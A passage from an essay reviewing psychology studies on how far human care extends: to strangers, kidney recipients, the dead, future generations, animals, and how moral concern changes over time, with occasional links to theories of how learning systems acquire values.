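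On a measure based on all their choices, the American students' generosity towards a needier person who wasn't a relative fell from about 0.7 at position 1 to 0.4 at position 20. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, closeness made no detectable difference. In all three places, people gave less to those who were better off than themselves.

The American result shows that social discounting doesn't depend on hoping for thanks. The other two results count against the idea that concern starts with familiar people and weakens from there. They fit a concept of need that carries value by itself, but they also fit a norm of sharing with whoever has least, which is common where a bad harvest can ruin anyone. The study provides limited evidence about strangers because its main analysis covered only the 20 people each participant felt closest to.

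Broader surveys also suggest that upbringing and institutions affect how people treat strangers. Using surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden's *Universalism* (2025) found that how far altruism depends on the relationship between giver and recipient varies with a society's economic, political and religious organisation. People in more universalist countries also trust a wider range of others. idw's *People like to share* (2026) describes an experiment across 25 nations in which people were more generous towards foreigners whose culture they saw as similar to their own. Norms could explain this, as could Millidge's idea that empathy extends to those who resemble us.

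### One child or three million

If imagined scenes drive care for strangers, giving donors a face to imagine should make them more generous. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reported that it does. The researchers paid 121 people on an American campus $5 each for completing a survey about technology, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics, such as the number of children affected by food shortages in Malawi, which was more than three million. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old from Mali. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect.

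Half the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. The lesson didn't significantly increase gifts in response to the statistics, but it cut the average gift to Rokia to $1.36. In another experiment, with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 when the letter contained both. Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy drives gifts to a single child and that careful thought weakens that sympathy without replacing it.

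Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the research with a much larger sample and a preregistered plan, and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a replication database, puts the effect at zero, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent of the variation in giving. In the first of the original experiments, the effect accounted for 6 percent. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 earlier results, allowing for journals' preference for positive findings, and put the average correlation between identification and giving at 0.002.

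*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) supports part of the original idea. Across its five studies, with nearly 8,000 people, more vivid information about a child made people feel more but did not make them offer more. For example, people offered an average of $64 towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children if the appeal included a photograph of one of them, and $73 if it didn't, a difference that chance could explain. In the first experiment by Small and colleagues, a photograph instead raised donations without reliably raising people's ratings of their own feelings. Neither pattern supports the simple explanation that seeing a face makes people feel more and therefore give more.

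The order of the questions mattered more than the photograph. People offered more for the 20 children if they had first said how much they would give to one of them ($90 on average, compared with $47), and in other studies they offered more if they had first rated their feelings. People learned nothing new from these questions, which only changed what they were thinking about when they decided. A shard theorist would expect that to matter. But the offers were hypothetical, and someone who has just reported strong feelings may be embarrassed to offer little.

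An older experiment gave donors no picture at all. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to help a charity build a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had already selected the family and others that it was about to do so, but nobody was told anything about which family it was. People gave more when the charity had already chosen, even though they had no more to imagine than the other group and knew only that a definite family was waiting. This would be good evidence that a concept can move people without a scene to imagine, but it needs a large replication, given the failure to replicate the Rokia result.

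### Giving without an audience

Anonymous gifts are the usual evidence that people want more than approval. In the experiment that gave people $10,000 each, the researchers asked half the recipients to post about their spending on Twitter and the rest to keep it private. They expected the public group to be more generous, but the two groups gave similar amounts.

In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues tested 7,978 people in dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They varied whether participants knew how their decision would affect the other person and whether anyone could observe it. Dolan (2025) reports in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* that people were more generous when they knew the consequences, apparently out of guilt rather than worry about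 being judged.

These results make it unlikely that people help strangers mainly because somebody is watching. They are weaker evidence against imagined approval as a motive, since a person can feel admirable in private. Guilt is also ambiguous, because people feel it both when they have hurt someone they care about and when they have broken a rule they learned as children. A better test would let donors choose between a charity that thanks them warmly and one that never writes but helps twice as many people. Wanting to feel approved of would be a reason to pick the first, but donors who care about the strangers should pick the second.

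### Giving a kidney to a stranger

A few people undergo surgery to give a kidney to a stranger. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, studied 132 of them, along with heroic rescuers, aid workers and others who had done something comparably rare for other people. On the social discounting task, the kidney donors' *k* was about a quarter as large as that of ordinary adults (its natural logarithm was 1.33 lower, and e⁻¹·³³ ≈ 0.26), with a margin of error from about a tenth to two-thirds.

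At the earlier values of *k*, an ordinary person (0.05) gives up $71 for person 1 and $12.50 for person 100, while a donor (0.013) gives up $74 and $33. Donors differ mainly in that their generosity falls less with distance, and they don't seem less loyal to those close to them. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that such people care more than others about preventing harm and no less about their own group.

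Taught norms are a weak explanation for donating a kidney to a stranger, because hardly anyone teaches children to do it. Expected approval is harder to dismiss, because the donor's family and doctors know about the operation even if the recipient is anonymous. Rhoads and colleagues argue that reputation can't fully explain the donations, and the discounting task supports them. Donors were unusually generous to acquaintances in small choices about money, and someone who only wanted to be admired for one spectacular act would have no reason to be. However, the researchers tested the donors after the operation, so donating may have changed how they answered.

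Donors also don't seem to be trying to escape painful scenes in their own heads. They scored lower than other people on personal distress, the tendency to become upset for oneself when someone else is in trouble. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, kidney donors to strangers rated their own empathy no higher than other people did. Measurements of their brains may not match their questionnaire answers, however. In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 other people and found that the donors' right amygdala, a region involved in detecting threat and distress, was larger and responded more strongly to frightened faces.

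At the other extreme, *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) reports that generosity fell more steeply with social distance in 288 adults with very high psychopathy scores than in 427 comparable adults. People who react strongly to a face in front of them may therefore also care more about those they never see. If so, the sensory reaction could have trained the concern for strangers, as Turner would expect. Byrnes could reply that a single innate circuit produces both. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure children's responses to faces and follow the children until they were old enough to give to strangers.

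### The dead

Freud argued in 1917 that mourners recover by withdrawing their attachment from the dead person bit by bit, which sounds a lot like extinction. *Continuing Bonds* (1996), a book edited by Klass, Silverman and Nickman, collected studies of people who had kept their attachment. Bereaved children talked to a dead parent, kept the parent's belongings and felt that the parent was watching them. Many adults also continued a relationship with someone who had died while getting on with their lives.

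Attachment to a person can last for decades after that person has stopped supplying any reward. But much of what mourners do comforts the mourner. A woman who wears her dead father's watch may want to feel close to him, and she also gets daily reminders of him and sympathy from relatives who notice the watch. If she also does things for his sake that bring her no comfort, that would show she cares about him and not just about feeling close to him.

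Brain scans suggest that longing for the dead and caring about them are partly separate. In *Craving love?* (2008), O'Connor and colleagues showed 23 women photographs of a mother or sister who had died of breast cancer. In the 11 women with severe, prolonged grief, the pictures activated the nucleus accumbens, one of the regions where dopamine signals reward, and the response was stronger in women who reported more yearning. The 12 women who had adapted to their loss did not show this response. The first group's brains may still have predicted a reward that never came, or thinking of the dead woman may itself have been rewarding. The women who had adapted presumably still loved their mothers and sisters, so lasting love may not need this response. The study was small, and the women were not asked what they would do for the dead.

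The best evidence would be people keeping promises to the dead when nobody could find out, but researchers can't observe such cases, so they have to rely on decisions that others witness. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain, about nine in ten families agree to donation when they know their relative wanted it, and only about half do when they don't know. The dead person's wish clearly affects the decision. But knowing the wish may also make a terrible decision easier, and families may feel some pressure because a nurse is waiting for their answer.

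Approval can even seem to come from the dead. In *Reasoning about dead agents reveals possible adaptive trends*, Bering, McLeod and Shackelford (2005) told some students that people had seen a dead student's ghost in the testing room. Those students were less inclined to cheat on a computer test. A mourner who keeps a secret promise may likewise be influenced by an imagined witness, perhaps without believing in ghosts.

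Suppose a widow has promised to scatter her husband's ashes on a beach a day's journey away, and no one will ever ask whether she did. She then finds a note in which he wrote that he had come to prefer the garden. If she only felt bound by her promise, she can now scatter the ashes wherever is convenient. If she cares about what he wanted, she will choose the garden, although she never promised to. A widow who only wants to stop picturing his disappointment will also choose the garden, but a drug that made her forget it all would satisfy her just as well. A widow who cares about his wish would not take the drug until she had scattered the ashes in the garden.

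## Future generations

Nobody has ever seen, heard or touched a person who will be born in 2300, whereas a widow can remember her husband's voice. No such future person has ever made anyone feel anything. Some people still worry about them, and a few spend their careers trying to make sure that they exist and live well.

### No feedback, before or after

Neither past rewards nor the hope of news can explain care for people who will live three centuries from now. Past rewards may explain care for an absent friend, and the hope of news may sustain care for a missing child. But these future people have supplied no rewards, and anyone who helps them now will die long before finding out whether the help did any good. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* quotes two psychologists, Markowitz and Shariff, who observe that distant generations "can neither help us out of reciprocity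 for our actions" nor punish us for doing nothing.

Some future people will meet people who are alive today. A woman whose daughter is pregnant will soon hold a grandchild, and a nurse who isn't born yet may look after her when she is old. The future people strictly beyond our senses are those born about a century from now or later, when nearly everyone alive today will be dead.

It also isn't settled who these people will be. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that if your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have come from a different egg and sperm and would not have been you. A large change in energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two or three centuries it may produce an entirely different population. Suppose a country burns all its coal, and the people of 2300 have hard but bearable lives as a result.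 They can't say the country made them worse off, because if it had left the coal in the ground, they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Many people still think the country did something wrong. Their concern can't be for particular individuals, as the parent's is for one missing child. They care about whoever turns out to be alive then, and that may be nobody. Future people are an extreme case of a model-dependent object, because the carer knows them only by a description that different people could fit.

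### Leaving something for the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) used a game to test whether people would leave resources for others who could not repay them. Five people, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If together they took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, every later group got nothing. Each generation had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. The players were Americans recruited online, who earned 50 cents for taking part and up to a dollar more from the game. Taking a fair share of 10 units therefore cost a player half the possible bonus.

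When players chose individually, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed because in most groups a minority of players emptied them. Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools. Eighteen went on to a second generation, but only four of those were full when it began. Two were full for the third generation and none for the fourth.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools then survived for as long as their games lasted. Without a vote, all five players have to show restraint. If each player independently has a 68 percent chance of taking 10 units and otherwise takes 20, this happens in only 0.68⁵, or 15 percent, of groups. With a median vote, three restrained players are enough, which happens in 81 percent of groups. Voting also raised the proportion of restrained players to 88 percent, perhaps because they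 no longer feared that others would waste their sacrifice. At that proportion, 99 percent of groups have a restrained majority.

So how long a pool lasts reflects the rules more than how much people care. Individual players' choices are more informative, though votes are weaker evidence than choices made without a vote. A vote for restraint costs the voter something only if the other four are evenly split. With 88 percent of players restrained, that happens about 7 percent of the time, so voting for restraint rarely reduces the voter's earnings. Without a vote, a player who held back gave up 10 units for certain and, on the same assumptions, had only about a one in five chance that the other four would also hold back. Most players held back anyway, though the 10 units were worth only 50 cents.

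Hauser and colleagues also varied the terms of the vote. Lowering the safe limit by 10 units, so that players had to give up more to stay within it, reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Reducing the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced the pool's chance of survival by about 5. When the vote bound only three of the five players, the other two could take what they liked, and most pools failed. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three.

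The "future generations" in this game were living adults who would log in later. Some later versions brought them even closer. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, groups of three had to give up €15 of their combined €30 to keep the game going, and all four generations came from the same session of 12 people. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* describes a version where the next group played about a week later. The beneficiaries in these games cannot repay the givers, but they are much like the anonymous strangers in other giving experiments.

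These experiments can also mix in self-interest. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 percent chance of being in the next generation themselves. This made them more cooperative, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the chatter made the group seem larger and the players' own chance of benefiting seem smaller.

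### How far ahead concern reaches

*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a principle of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy that decisions should take account of the seventh generation to come. The researchers asked 603 Americans how many future generations, at 25 years each, people should have in mind when making collective decisions. Most participants belonged to a group whose average answer was nine. A smaller group, about a fifth of the sample, averaged 19. On a separate questionnaire, this smaller group showed strong concern for the near future and no less for the distant future. When the researchers asked another 593 people how far ahead governments should look, the corresponding averages were eight and 14 generations.

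The averages probably overstate the typical respondent's concern for future generations. In the group that averaged nine, the standard deviation was 17, so a few very large answers pulled the average up. The question also began with the statement that most of us share a duty to protect the world for future generations, which likely discouraged people from answering "none".

In a later study, Law and colleagues had 528 people rate their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. The larger group's average stayed above 1 through the seventh generation and fell to 0.92 for the eighth. The apparent match with the Haudenosaunee principle depends on treating 1 as a cutoff, but 1 is just a point on the scale, and 0.92 is hardly different. The smaller group still gave the fiftieth generation an average of 1.22. Results depended heavily on the method. When people had to divide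 100 points of concern among the present and future generations, they gave more than half to the present.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Future-Thinking*, likewise found a bias towards the present across five studies with 1,652 people. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports that people rank future generations below marginalised groups alive today, and below animals and plants. The main reason may be that most people see future generations as strangers, rather than that those generations are distant in time. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, tested 5,801 students in 12 countries. How steeply students' generosity fell with social distance predicted their concern for future people better than their impatience for their own rewards did.

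### Feeling less and giving almost as much

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno told 399 people about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging, either now or in 25 years. People felt somewhat less distressed about the future Mary (*d* = 0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation), but their estimates of her pain didn't reliably differ between the two versions. A second study, which asked 672 people about a respiratory illness, gave similar results. The participants apparently understood that future pain hurts as much as present pain, but still felt less distressed about it.

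The researchers then offered 2,448 people the chance to donate up to $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution, and carried out the decisions of five of them, chosen at random. Half read that the charity helps people living today, and half that it helps people living 200 years from now. The second group felt about 12 percent less empathy for the sufferers but gave only about 6 percent less, an average of $9.89 compared with $10.50 (*d* = 0.09). That is surprisingly generous, though it is easy to give away money that you will probably never receive. Some donors may also have known that clean air helps people now.

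People showed a much stronger preference for the present when they had to choose directly between present and future people. Coleman and DeSteno asked whether people would rather treat three patients today or 300 in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.2. Doubts about whether treatment would still be needed in 50 years could explain part of this, but only very strong doubts would cancel out a hundredfold difference in numbers.

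People who express equal concern for all generations seem to act on that concern more than others do. According to Law and colleagues' *Mapping* paper, they give more to charities that work on the future and put more mental effort into raising money for them. They don't appear to neglect the living to do this. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) compared longtermists, who think protecting the distant future is a moral priority, with others in studies of 4,032 people. The longtermists also had more regard for socially distant people alive today, so whatever makes their care unusual isn't specific to the future.

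### Descendants, legacy, humanity or fairness

People who say they care about future generations may mean different things. Some picture their own great-great-grandchildren. This care could easily have spread from children they have held, but family ties weaken over generations. A descendant seven generations from now will have up to 128 ancestors in your generation, including you.

Others want to be remembered well. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) studied 312 Americans and asked some of them to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. The essay writers gave $3.34 on average and the others $2.31 (*d* = 0.34). But the essay may have raised donations by bringing future generations to mind, since its instructions told people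 to think about how they would benefit those generations and the comparison group wrote nothing. A test of whether a stronger wish for a legacy explained the larger donations was inconclusive.

Wanting to leave a legacy also differs from devotion to one's family. *Reflecting on your legacy could make you more philanthropic, new research finds* (2024) describes experiments in which thinking about legacy led people to leave more to charity instead of to relatives.

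Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, proposed that people help future generations partly so that something of themselves survives their death, and so should favour them more when reminded of death. *It's Only a Matter of Time*, by Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, tested this. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy* describes it, people in a lottery for $1,000 could promise part of the prize to a charity for the poor. Those who had just read about a passenger's death on a plane promised more if the charity would help people in the future rather than now. The result needs replicating, because Many Labs 4, a large project, later failed to reproduce a classic effect of death reminders on people's attitudes.

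Wade-Benzoni calls such generosity "a dramatic form of self-interest". It is an unusual form, because a man who wants people to admire him in 2300 wants something he will never perceive. His wish is aimed at a latent thing as much as a wish for their happiness would be, unless he only wants the comfort of believing that they will admire him. One could test this by offering him a choice between a statue that he knows the city will quietly melt down after his death and a smaller one that will stand for centuries. On Byrnes's account, Approval Reward could have trained either wish.

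Some people may care about a group that continues while its members change, such as a nation or humanity. In another of Wade-Benzoni's experiments, participants played a vice-president of an energy company and decided how much of a new energy supply to leave for others. Reminders of death made them leave more for future users, and their willingness to help depended on how connected they felt to the recipients. Loyalty to a group can start with smiles and praise from living members, and it avoids the non-identity problem because the group's supporters don't mind which individuals carry it on.

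A principle of fairness also avoids the problem. In six experiments, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky (*Leaving a legacy*) found that people were more generous to later generations, and felt more guilt and shame, when passing on burdens than when passing on benefits. If people cared only about how well off their successors would be, it shouldn't matter much whether a decision left them a smaller debt or a larger gift. A rule against leaving your problems to others explains the difference better. Similarly, Law and colleagues found that people's sense of obligation extended about twice as many generations ahead as their concern did. Parents and teachers reward children for following such rules long before the children hear about people living centuries from now.

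### How the value could have got there

The simplest explanation is that the value of living people spreads to anyone who counts as a person. The conditioning rule from the earlier calculation allows for this, but it also predicts that the effect won't last. Let *w*ₚ be the learned weight of "this is a person" and *w*ᶠ the weight of "far in the future". Meeting living people brings a reward of 1, so *w*ₚ rises to 1. The first thought of someone in 2300 then has a value of *w*ₚ + *w*ᶠ = 1 + 0 = 1, but no reward follows it. If the learner keeps meeting living people and keeps having unrewarded thoughts of future ones, *w*ₚ settles at 1 and *w*ᶠ at −1, so future people end up with a value of zero. The rule therefore predicts that the more often someone thinks about future people, the less they will care about them.

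The available evidence points the other way, though it covers only minutes. Coleman and DeSteno asked some of their 1,179 participants to spend 30 seconds imagining the facial expression and sounds of a person named Mary as she falls ill 200 years from now. This raised their empathy to the level that other participants felt for a Mary living today. Byrnes's theory predicts something similar, since it implies that a vividly imagined face can produce reward whatever century the person lives in. The theory does less to explain why anyone would care about the fiftieth generation when there is no particular face to imagine.

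Argument may play a larger part in concern for distant generations. Law and colleagues asked some participants to imagine picking up broken glass that they had dropped on a hiking trail. They then gave these participants reasons to think that people matter whenever they live and that present choices affect future people, and asked them to write about these ideas. Their average concern stayed above the edge of the moral circle for people living up to about 1,000 years from now, compared with 250 years among participants who didn't do the exercise. The increase in concern was modest (*d* = 0.34), but ratings fall so slowly at that distance that a small increase moves the edge by centuries. Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to hear, and the study didn't test whether the change lasted. Still, participants could extend their concern to the fortieth generation by accepting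 a general claim about people and applying it, without being rewarded for thinking about that generation.

Care for future generations is strong evidence that motivation can attach to a concept whose object has never caused a sensation, but weak evidence that reward strengthened the concept directly. Someone may have learned from ordinary rewards to care about suffering and to dislike being inconsistent, and then concluded that the suffering of future people matters too. Or they may have friends who admire people who think about the long term. Because that approval comes while they are thinking about future people, it could strengthen their concern in the way Turner describes, but it could equally strengthen their wish to be the sort of person who talks about future people.

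Other apes also learn from reward and seem to care about their companions, but as far as anyone knows, none has ever given something up for the sake of apes not yet born. Language probably explains this difference, perhaps because it lets humans persuade and praise one another, or perhaps only because an animal without it can't form the idea of a century.

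## How moral concern grows, shrinks and shifts

If a short written exercise can extend someone's concern to the fortieth generation, other experiences may shrink it just as quickly. Designers need to know whether a learner can come to care about things it only infers, and whether that care will last.

People usually picture the scope of moral concern as a circle, an image that comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). The circle contains the beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. Singer argued that it had grown from family and tribe to nation and race, and was starting to include all human beings. He thought reasoning drove the growth, because people who have to justify their conduct to others can't just say that their own interests matter more. Once they accept this within the tribe, he argued, they have no good reason to stop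 at its edge. Graham (2017) describes a tension many people feel between caring more for those close to them and extending concern as far as they can. How they resolve it varies by person and situation.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose three people stop eating pork in the same month for different reasons, and their shopping receipts look the same. Ana has read that pigs feel pain much as dogs do, which she used to doubt. Ben never doubted it, but he now thinks a pig's pain matters nearly as much as a person's. Carla has moved in with a vegetarian who does all the cooking.

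Let *q* be how strongly someone believes a being can suffer, *w* the weight they give to each unit of its suffering, and *c* what they would have to give up to prevent it. They act when *w* × *q* is greater than *c*. Ana's *q* has risen, Ben's *w* has risen, and Carla's *c* has fallen. Value drift in the strict sense is a change in *w*, so only Ben's values have changed. If Ana learned that the research was wrong, she could go back to eating pork without changing her values.

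C. S. Lewis argued that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which doesn't prove that anyone became kinder. Likewise, a campaigner for insect welfare and a neighbour who swats flies may give suffering the same weight and disagree only about whether flies can suffer.

But beliefs sometimes depend on what is convenient. In an experiment published in 2012 by Brock Bastian and colleagues, people who expected to eat beef or lamb shortly afterwards attributed less of a mind to the animal than people who expected to eat fruit. This looks like a change in *q*, but it also suggests a low *w*, because someone who gave much weight to a cow's suffering would want to be right about how much of a mind it has.

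### Measuring the circle

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale that measures degrees of moral concern, whereas in Singer's image a being is either inside the circle or outside it. Respondents place each of 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, in one of four zones. An entity scores 3 in the innermost zone, where the respondent feels personally responsible for its welfare, and 0 outside the boundary, where concern would be "extreme or nonsensical". Totals run from 0 to 90.

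In the first study, 117 Americans had an average score of 44, with a standard deviation of 12. They ranked family and friends highest, followed by their own groups, people they revered, stigmatised people and outsiders. The more sentient animals came next, followed by the environment, the less sentient animals and plants. Villains ranked last, below plants, so people can evidently lose most of their moral standing through their actions. In later studies, people with higher scores volunteered more and were more likely to say they would die to save others.

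Different patterns of moral concern can produce the same total score. Someone who puts ten entities in the innermost zone and leaves out the other 20 scores 30, as does someone who gives all 30 entities minimal concern. A person could move from the first pattern to the second without their score changing. The scale also doesn't separate *q* from *w*, since a respondent who leaves an animal out may think it feels nothing or may not care what it feels.

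Scores also fluctuate. *Moral expansiveness short form* reports moderate reliability over time for a shorter version of the scale. Suppose that scores on the full scale from two occasions correlated at 0.7 although nobody had really changed. With a standard deviation of 12.3, one person in 20 would still show a difference of more than about 19 points. Detecting drift in a single person would therefore require a very large change or many measurements.

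In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" to divide among 16 categories, from immediate family to all things in existence. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). In a separate task, participants clicked on the ring that best showed how far their moral circle extended, and the researchers made one heatmap of the clicks for liberals and another for conservatives.

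Those heatmaps became a meme, as PsyPost describes. According to Know Your Meme, conservatives have used them since 2024 to argue that liberals care less about their own families than about strangers. But the larger rings include the smaller ones, so someone who clicked on an outer ring was marking how far their concern extended, family included. The paper's caption encouraged this misreading by describing the heatmaps as showing "highest moral allocation". *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026) tested the claim in samples totalling about 5,100 people. Both liberals and conservatives gave their own groups the most concern. When people could rate each entity freely, those who cared more about distant beings didn't care less about close ones.

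A fixed budget can also make growing concern look like shrinking concern. Suppose a woman has 60 units of care for her family and 40 for strangers, and then develops 25 for animals. She cares about her family as much as before, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 48. Waytz and colleagues recognised this problem and let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked. The totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. Political views didn't predict the total, but they still weakly predicted the share that went to humans (a correlation of 0.14).

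### Across history

The historical case that moral concern has expanded relies partly on declining violence. Kirkland (2022) cites a 10- to 50-fold drop in deaths by violence in Europe between the Middle Ages and the 20th century, and links modern peace to a considerable growth in moral concern. Crimston and colleagues add that Spain took steps towards giving great apes basic rights in 2008, and that New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2012.

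Falling violence is a change in conduct, though, and may not reflect greater moral concern, because courts and police deter killing whatever people feel about their neighbours. Meanwhile, people now slaughter around 80 billion land animals a year for food, far more than before the animal rights movement began.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that moral concern seems to have expanded over history only if we ignore the beings people have stopped caring about. Ancient societies went to great trouble for gods, spirits and sacred places, almost all of which modern ethics leaves out. Many people also neglect their ancestors' graves and no longer make offerings to them. People who believe moral concern has expanded don't count the gods as a loss, because they think gods don't exist. Gwern objects that this assumes the conclusion, since every addition then counts as progress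 and no removal counts as a loss. Abortion raises the same difficulty, because whether it excludes millions of human beings a year depends on whether a fetus is regarded as one.

People probably dropped most of the gods from the circle because they stopped believing in them. That is a change in *q*, not in *w*. But it doesn't explain why some people still profess a religion and rarely practice it. If their devotion has declined faster than their belief, either *w* has fallen or worship has become more burdensome. Ancestors are harder to classify. People still believe their great-grandparents existed, but they may no longer believe that the dead notice neglect, or they may live too far from the graves.

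The history of the Whanganui River fits Gwern's account better than Singer's. The Māori of the region regard the river as an ancestor, so the law restored a standing that European settlers had ignored. Whether the law expanded moral concern depends on whose concern we measure and from what date.

Neither version shows that human values have drifted in one direction. The evidence is mostly laws, customs and death rates, which combine all three kinds of change.

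### Across decades

Since the late 1970s, psychologists have used questionnaires to ask American students how much they agree with statements about, for example, feeling tender concern for people less fortunate than themselves. In 2011, Sara Konrath and colleagues combined the answers of nearly 14,000 students and found that empathy had fallen sharply between 1979 and 2009, according to Scientific American. Vox's *Compassion is making a comeback in America* reports that the average student in 2009 scored lower on empathy than 75 percent of students three decades earlier. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is a fall of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

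Konrath, Davis and colleagues extended the analysis to 2018 in *The Kids Are Alright* (2022) and found that empathy had declined until 2008, then begun to rise after the Great Recession. The full paper, *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (2024), reports increases in students' concern for others and their tendency to take other people's perspectives. Two large national surveys showed similar increases. According to Scientific American, young people's empathy a decade after its low point was higher than at any time in the previous 39 years.

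The level of concern that young Americans reported after growing up changed between 1979 and 2009, but these were different students, so no individual's values need have changed. Their genes can't have changed much in 30 years, so roughly the same innate drives must be compatible with quite different levels of concern. Turner and Byrnes could both accept this, since both think experience shapes what people care about.

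The scores are also self-reports, and students may have become more or less willing to describe themselves as tender. They don't record whom the students had in mind, so a student who reported great concern for the unfortunate could have been thinking only of people in their own town.

### From childhood to adulthood

Concern for animals seems to shrink as children grow up, whereas if reason expands the circle, children should start with their families and gradually include others. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults about two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 35 percent of the children saved the person, 28 percent saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85 percent saved the person and 8 percent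 the dog. When there were 100 dogs, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 percent of the adults saved the person.

The children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so the groups appear to differ in *w*, the weight they give to an animal's interests, and not in *q*. In a second study, 61 children and 64 adults said which boat a man who always does the right thing would save, and the results were similar. The children therefore weren't just favoring dogs out of a fondness they knew was morally irrelevant.

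Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, controlled participants' beliefs more tightly. They told a story in which a magical snowfall had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, while all of them could feel emotions and pain equally. The participants were 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards, about half of them children aged six to ten. They chose whether to save a person or a monkey, and the researchers scored the person as −1, the monkey as 1 and indecision as 0. When person and monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. Spanish adults averaged −0.60 and Spanish children −0.18.

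An average near zero could mean that children value both lives equally, or that they answer more or less at random. Random answers are less likely because, when the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries leaned towards saving it (0.41 and 0.45), while adults still leaned slightly towards the person. But when the choice was between one person and five monkeys, the Spanish children and adults didn't reliably differ, which a simple shift in weights doesn't explain.

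Regular contact with animals may increase children's concern for them. The first boat study scored children's choices from about −15 (always save the dogs) to 15 (always save the humans). Children who were regularly around dogs averaged −2.3, compared with 2.4 for other children. Those who were around dogs also favoured humans over pigs less strongly. Turner would expect this if the rewards of playing with a dog had strengthened a broader concern for animals. However, families who keep dogs may differ in other ways, and the smaller second study didn't find a reliable difference for either animal.

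Concern for people may narrow too. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which children heard about a child in need and a bystander who was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. Younger children in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda thought all three had to help. Older German and American children thought only parents had to. In India and Japan, older children generally kept the broader view, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger ones to say friends and strangers must help.

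The narrowing differs between countries, which suggests that children learn from the people around them how far obligation extends. If it came only from maturing brains, it should happen everywhere. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that older children understand better that helping means giving something up and that helping one person may mean not helping another, which would be a change in *c*. The review concerns judgements about duty, and children's behaviour is less clear. In some studies, for example, older children give more stickers to strangers than younger ones do.

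All these studies compare people of different ages at one time. Today's adults may have cared less about animals when they were six than today's six-year-olds do. To show that an individual's concern changes with age, researchers would have to ask the same children again at 30.

### Within months or years

Vegetarians who go back to eating meat are the best-known example of care that fades within an adult's life. In 2014 Faunalytics, a charity that does research for animal advocates, published a survey of 11,399 American adults. About 2 percent were vegetarian or vegan, and another 10 percent used to be, so roughly five in six people who had ever adopted such a diet had given it up. About a third of those who quit did so within three months, and more than half within a year.

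These figures are weak evidence of how long care for animals lasts. Most of the people who lapsed had adopted the diet for their health, and far fewer mentioned animals, so many of them had no such care to lose. Someone who gave up meat for two weeks to lose weight counts the same as someone who gave it up after visiting a slaughterhouse. People can also go back to eating meat because it is easier and still feel bad about it. More than a third of those who lapsed said they were interested in trying again, which suggests that some of them had changed only their behavior.

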